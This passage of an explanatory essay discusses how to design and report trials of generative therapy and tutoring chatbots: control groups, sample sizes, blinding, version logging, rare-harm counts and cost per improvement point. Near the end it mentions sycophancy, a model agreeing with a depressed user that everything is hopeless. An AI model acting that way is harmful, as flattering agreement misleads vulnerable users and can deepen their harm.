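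The figure of 900 comes from applying the same formula to a non-inferiority trial with the earlier margin of 1.3 points. It assumes the chatbot is truly half a point worse than the therapist, which is 0.8 points, or 0.13 standard deviations, short of the margin.

The groups don't have to be the same size. With 2,300 people in each of the two chatbot groups, about 560 with therapists and 50 on the waitlist would be enough, because most of the uncertainty in a lopsided comparison comes from the smaller group. The total is about 5,200 people, nearly nine in ten of whom are needed to compare the generative version with the script. The waitlist makes up only 1%, so dropping it would barely shrink the trial. A careful team would put more than 50 people on the waitlist, since real effects are often smaller than researchers expected.

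The NIH panel would probably be wary of this design. Freedland and colleagues write that answering one question well is better than answering several poorly, and that even three groups can produce confusing patterns. With four groups and no true differences, the chance of at least one significant result among the six comparisons is about one in five, so the researchers should name one main comparison in advance. The full design makes most sense for a public funder whose results many different buyers will use, while anyone with a single decision to make can drop a group.

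| Decision-maker | Main comparison | Group to drop first |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with no service | Generative against waitlist | Therapist, because the clinic can't provide one |
| Firm with a working script | Generative against script | Waitlist, because the firm won't withdraw its service |
| School choosing between tutors and generative software | Generative against human tutors | Script, if the school neither has one nor would buy one |
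| Regulator | Generative against a sham, which replaces the waitlist | Therapist, unless the company claims to match therapy |

If a school hopes to show that software is as good as tutors, it should include a group of pupils who get only ordinary lessons, to confirm that the tutors helped. For the same reason, a firm that makes a therapy app should include a waitlist group if it only wants to show that a cheaper new version is no worse than the old one.

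### What to match

To isolate the language model's effect, researchers should give both groups the same exercises, reminders, programme length and screen design, and staff should describe the two versions in the same way.

Whatever the trial's purpose, safety procedures should be the same for both groups. If staff read only the generative group's conversations and phone anyone who seems at risk, they give that group extra care and will miss any harm in the other group.

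Contact time is harder to handle. The FDA's briefing paper includes similar duration and frequency of use in its description of a good sham. But a language model may help by making people want to continue, and forcing both groups to spend the same time would remove that benefit. Freedland and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a new treatment has ten sessions and an established one has six. Extending the established treatment to ten sessions would make the comparison look fairer, but it would no longer show whether the new treatment beats the one patients actually get. A sensible compromise for chatbots is to offer both groups the same access and record how much they use it.

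When the aim is to choose between products, researchers shouldn't match the products on features that buyers would be paying for or giving up. They shouldn't slow down a script's replies, as the Lilobot experiment did, or give each tutor one pupil if the school could only afford one tutor for every five pupils.

The published report should state both what the researchers planned for the baseline group and what the group received in practice. In *Control intervention design for preclinical and clinical trials*, stroke researchers recommend reporting both, along with details of the local health system. Freedland, Mohr and colleagues warn in *Usual and unusual care* that researchers tend to underestimate the effects of care that participants get outside a study. In chatbot trials, this outside care now includes help from other chatbots.

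### Who should know which group is which

Blinding participants is realistic when both groups get versions of the same chatbot, as in the Woebot trial. Researchers can tell participants that everyone will get one of two versions, ask them early on how much they expect to benefit, and later ask which version they think they had. The FDA's paper also recommends testing the blinding procedures before the main trial and training staff the same way for both groups.

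People who analyse the data or rate transcripts can often remain blind even when participants can't. Campellone and colleagues blinded their statistician to group assignment. It also helps to measure outcomes that don't depend on a participant's opinion, such as an exam mark or whether a customer came back with the same problem.

Hiding from participants whether they are interacting with a human or an AI is harder to justify. The FDA's committee wanted labels that tell users they are interacting with AI. A trial that conceals this can help explain why a treatment works, but it measures a service that a clinic following the committee's advice couldn't offer.

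### Recording which model was tested

Nobody can repeat a trial whose report identifies the system only as "ChatGPT". Campellone and colleagues named the exact model behind each feature. The developer's instructions to the model and the safety filters matter too, so researchers should archive them and, if possible, keep the whole system unchanged until the last participant finishes.

The team may have to change the model during the trial because the supplier withdraws it or staff find a dangerous fault. The team should then log which version produced each reply and keep randomly assigning new participants to both groups. Comparing people who joined in the same period keeps the team from mistaking the effects of a change in season or participants for the effect of a change of model.

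After the trial, the developer will want to update the system. Guerrieri (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, describes the FDA's predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, how it will test them, and their risks and benefits. Guerrieri also lists questions the FDA hasn't settled for generative devices, including how specific such a plan can be and what limits to put on automatic updates.

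The amount of retesting should depend on the change. After correcting a sentence in the instructions, a developer could rerun a fixed set of test conversations, including some with users in crisis. A new model also calls for a randomised comparison with the current version, which is now the baseline. A new kind of therapy needs its own trial, as the clinical researcher Patricia Areán told the FDA's committee. A company can't use its supplier's documents as a substitute for this work. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that, under the 2026 discussion paper, companies would still have to demonstrate the safety and effectiveness of their own devices even if the FDA had a file on the underlying model.

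Comparing each version only with the last one risks letting small losses add up. With a margin of 1.3 points, three releases in a row could each be 1 point worse than the one before and still pass, which would wipe out the chatbot's 3-point lead over the waitlist. Developers should therefore compare new versions with an older baseline from time to time.

### Harms that average scores miss

Suppose 990 of 1,000 users improve by 3 points and the other 10 get worse by 10. The average improvement is 2.87 points, almost the same as if all 1,000 had improved by 3. Researchers should therefore report how many people in each group got clearly worse, and count emergencies separately. The baseline group needs the same counts, because a script can also send someone in crisis to the wrong exercise.

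Even a large trial provides little evidence about rare harms. If none of *n* people has a serious problem, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in *n*. The Woebot trial recorded no serious adverse events among the 81 people who used the generative version, which is compatible with a rate of 1 in 27. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 users without an event, so harms this rare have to be measured by monitoring after release.

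The FDA's committee also wanted trials to report false-negative rates for safety events, meaning how often a system fails to detect that someone is in danger. If 20 users express suicidal intent and the system detects 18, it has missed 10%, but the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 32%. Researchers can find the two missed cases only by reading conversations that the system didn't flag.

Simulated users can provide many more test cases. Before their trial, Campellone and colleagues had testers play 42 invented people and found no violations of the safety rules. Researchers from MIT told the committee that they use simulated patients to test extreme situations without real patients' data. But a tester playing a suicidal person may write more clearly than someone who really is suicidal, so a good result in simulation isn't a reason to stop reading real conversations. The committee favoured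 a gradual approach that begins with clinicians overseeing the system.

Some harms take longer to appear. Committee members mentioned dependence on a chatbot and unhealthy attachment to it. A trial that counts every extra hour of use as a success would record both as benefits. The members wanted to know how well people function in daily life as well as how they score on questionnaires.

### Cost per outcome

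Buyers can work out what each extra point of improvement costs compared with a given baseline:

cost per extra point = (cost of new option − cost of baseline) ÷ (improvement with new option − improvement with baseline)

This example assumes that the script costs $5 per patient, the generative chatbot $40 including staff checks, and the therapist $600.

| Comparison (invented figures) | Extra cost | Extra improvement | Cost per extra point |
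|---|---|---|---|
| Script against waitlist | $5 | 2.5 points | $2 |
| Generative against waitlist | $40 | 3 points | $13 |
| Generative against script | $35 | 0.5 points | $70 |
| Therapist against generative | $560 | 0.5 points | $1,120 |

The chatbot's maker would probably quote $13, or even $7 if it divided $40 by the whole 6-point fall. A clinic already using the script would pay $70 for each point it gained. Even with 2,300 people per group, that figure could range from about $40 to $230, because dividing by a small, uncertain difference gives a very unstable result.

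Buyers already face this problem. Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates digital health products for insurers and employers, told the FDA's committee that self-guided tools for depression and anxiety generally saved money. John Torous, who criticized the Therabot trial's baseline, objected that many of the studies behind the institute's evaluations had used waitlists or other inactive controls. According to the minutes, Pearson agreed the concern was valid, said the institute had broken down its results by type of control, and added that the tools helped people without other care the most. An insurer whose members already have an app or a therapist shouldn't expect the same savings.

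### Do models change too fast for trials?

The main objection is that a developer may have replaced the model by the time the results come out. Zuckerman told the committee that it is nearly impossible to evaluate systems that change constantly. The Woebot trial seems to confirm this, since its model was out of date long before the paper appeared in 2025.

But the trial itself took only about six weeks, from the start of recruitment until the last participants finished around mid-November 2023. Most of the delay came afterwards. Researchers could post their main results within weeks and publish the full paper later.

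Another reply is that much of what a trial tests doesn't change with the model. The exercises, the safety checks and the procedures for calling in a human may stay the same for years. If an old model clearly beat a waitlist, a better one in the same product probably would too. That inference is reasonable but could be wrong, because newer models aren't better in every way. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, warned the committee about sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. A model that does better on medical exams could still be worse for a depressed person if it agrees that everything is hopeless.

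Researchers can also keep up with new versions by running a platform trial, in which they maintain a baseline group and add each version as it comes out. They compare each version only with people who joined the baseline group over the same period, because the baseline also changes as more people start using chatbots on their own. This suits companies with many users and outcomes they can measure in days, such as whether a customer's problem came back. It is much harder for a clinic that has to wait six months to see whether patients stay well.

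Nicholas Jacobson, who led the Therabot trial, told the committee that developers should test their own systems continually while the FDA audits how they do it. Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen wanted companies to deal with changes in a model's behaviour before approval, because he thought the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later. Jacobson's approach is more practical for frequent small updates, but it relies on companies to report their own bad news. Leo Celi and a colleague from MIT suggested requiring companies to let independent researchers test their models directly, which would partly address this problem.

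The objection applies most strongly to precise estimates of small differences. A half-point lead over a script may disappear with the next release of either system, and a trial of 4,600 people is an expensive way to measure it. A firm expecting such a small difference may do better to run a smaller trial that can rule out a serious loss, switch if the new version is cheap enough, and keep a random share of its users on the old one for a while.
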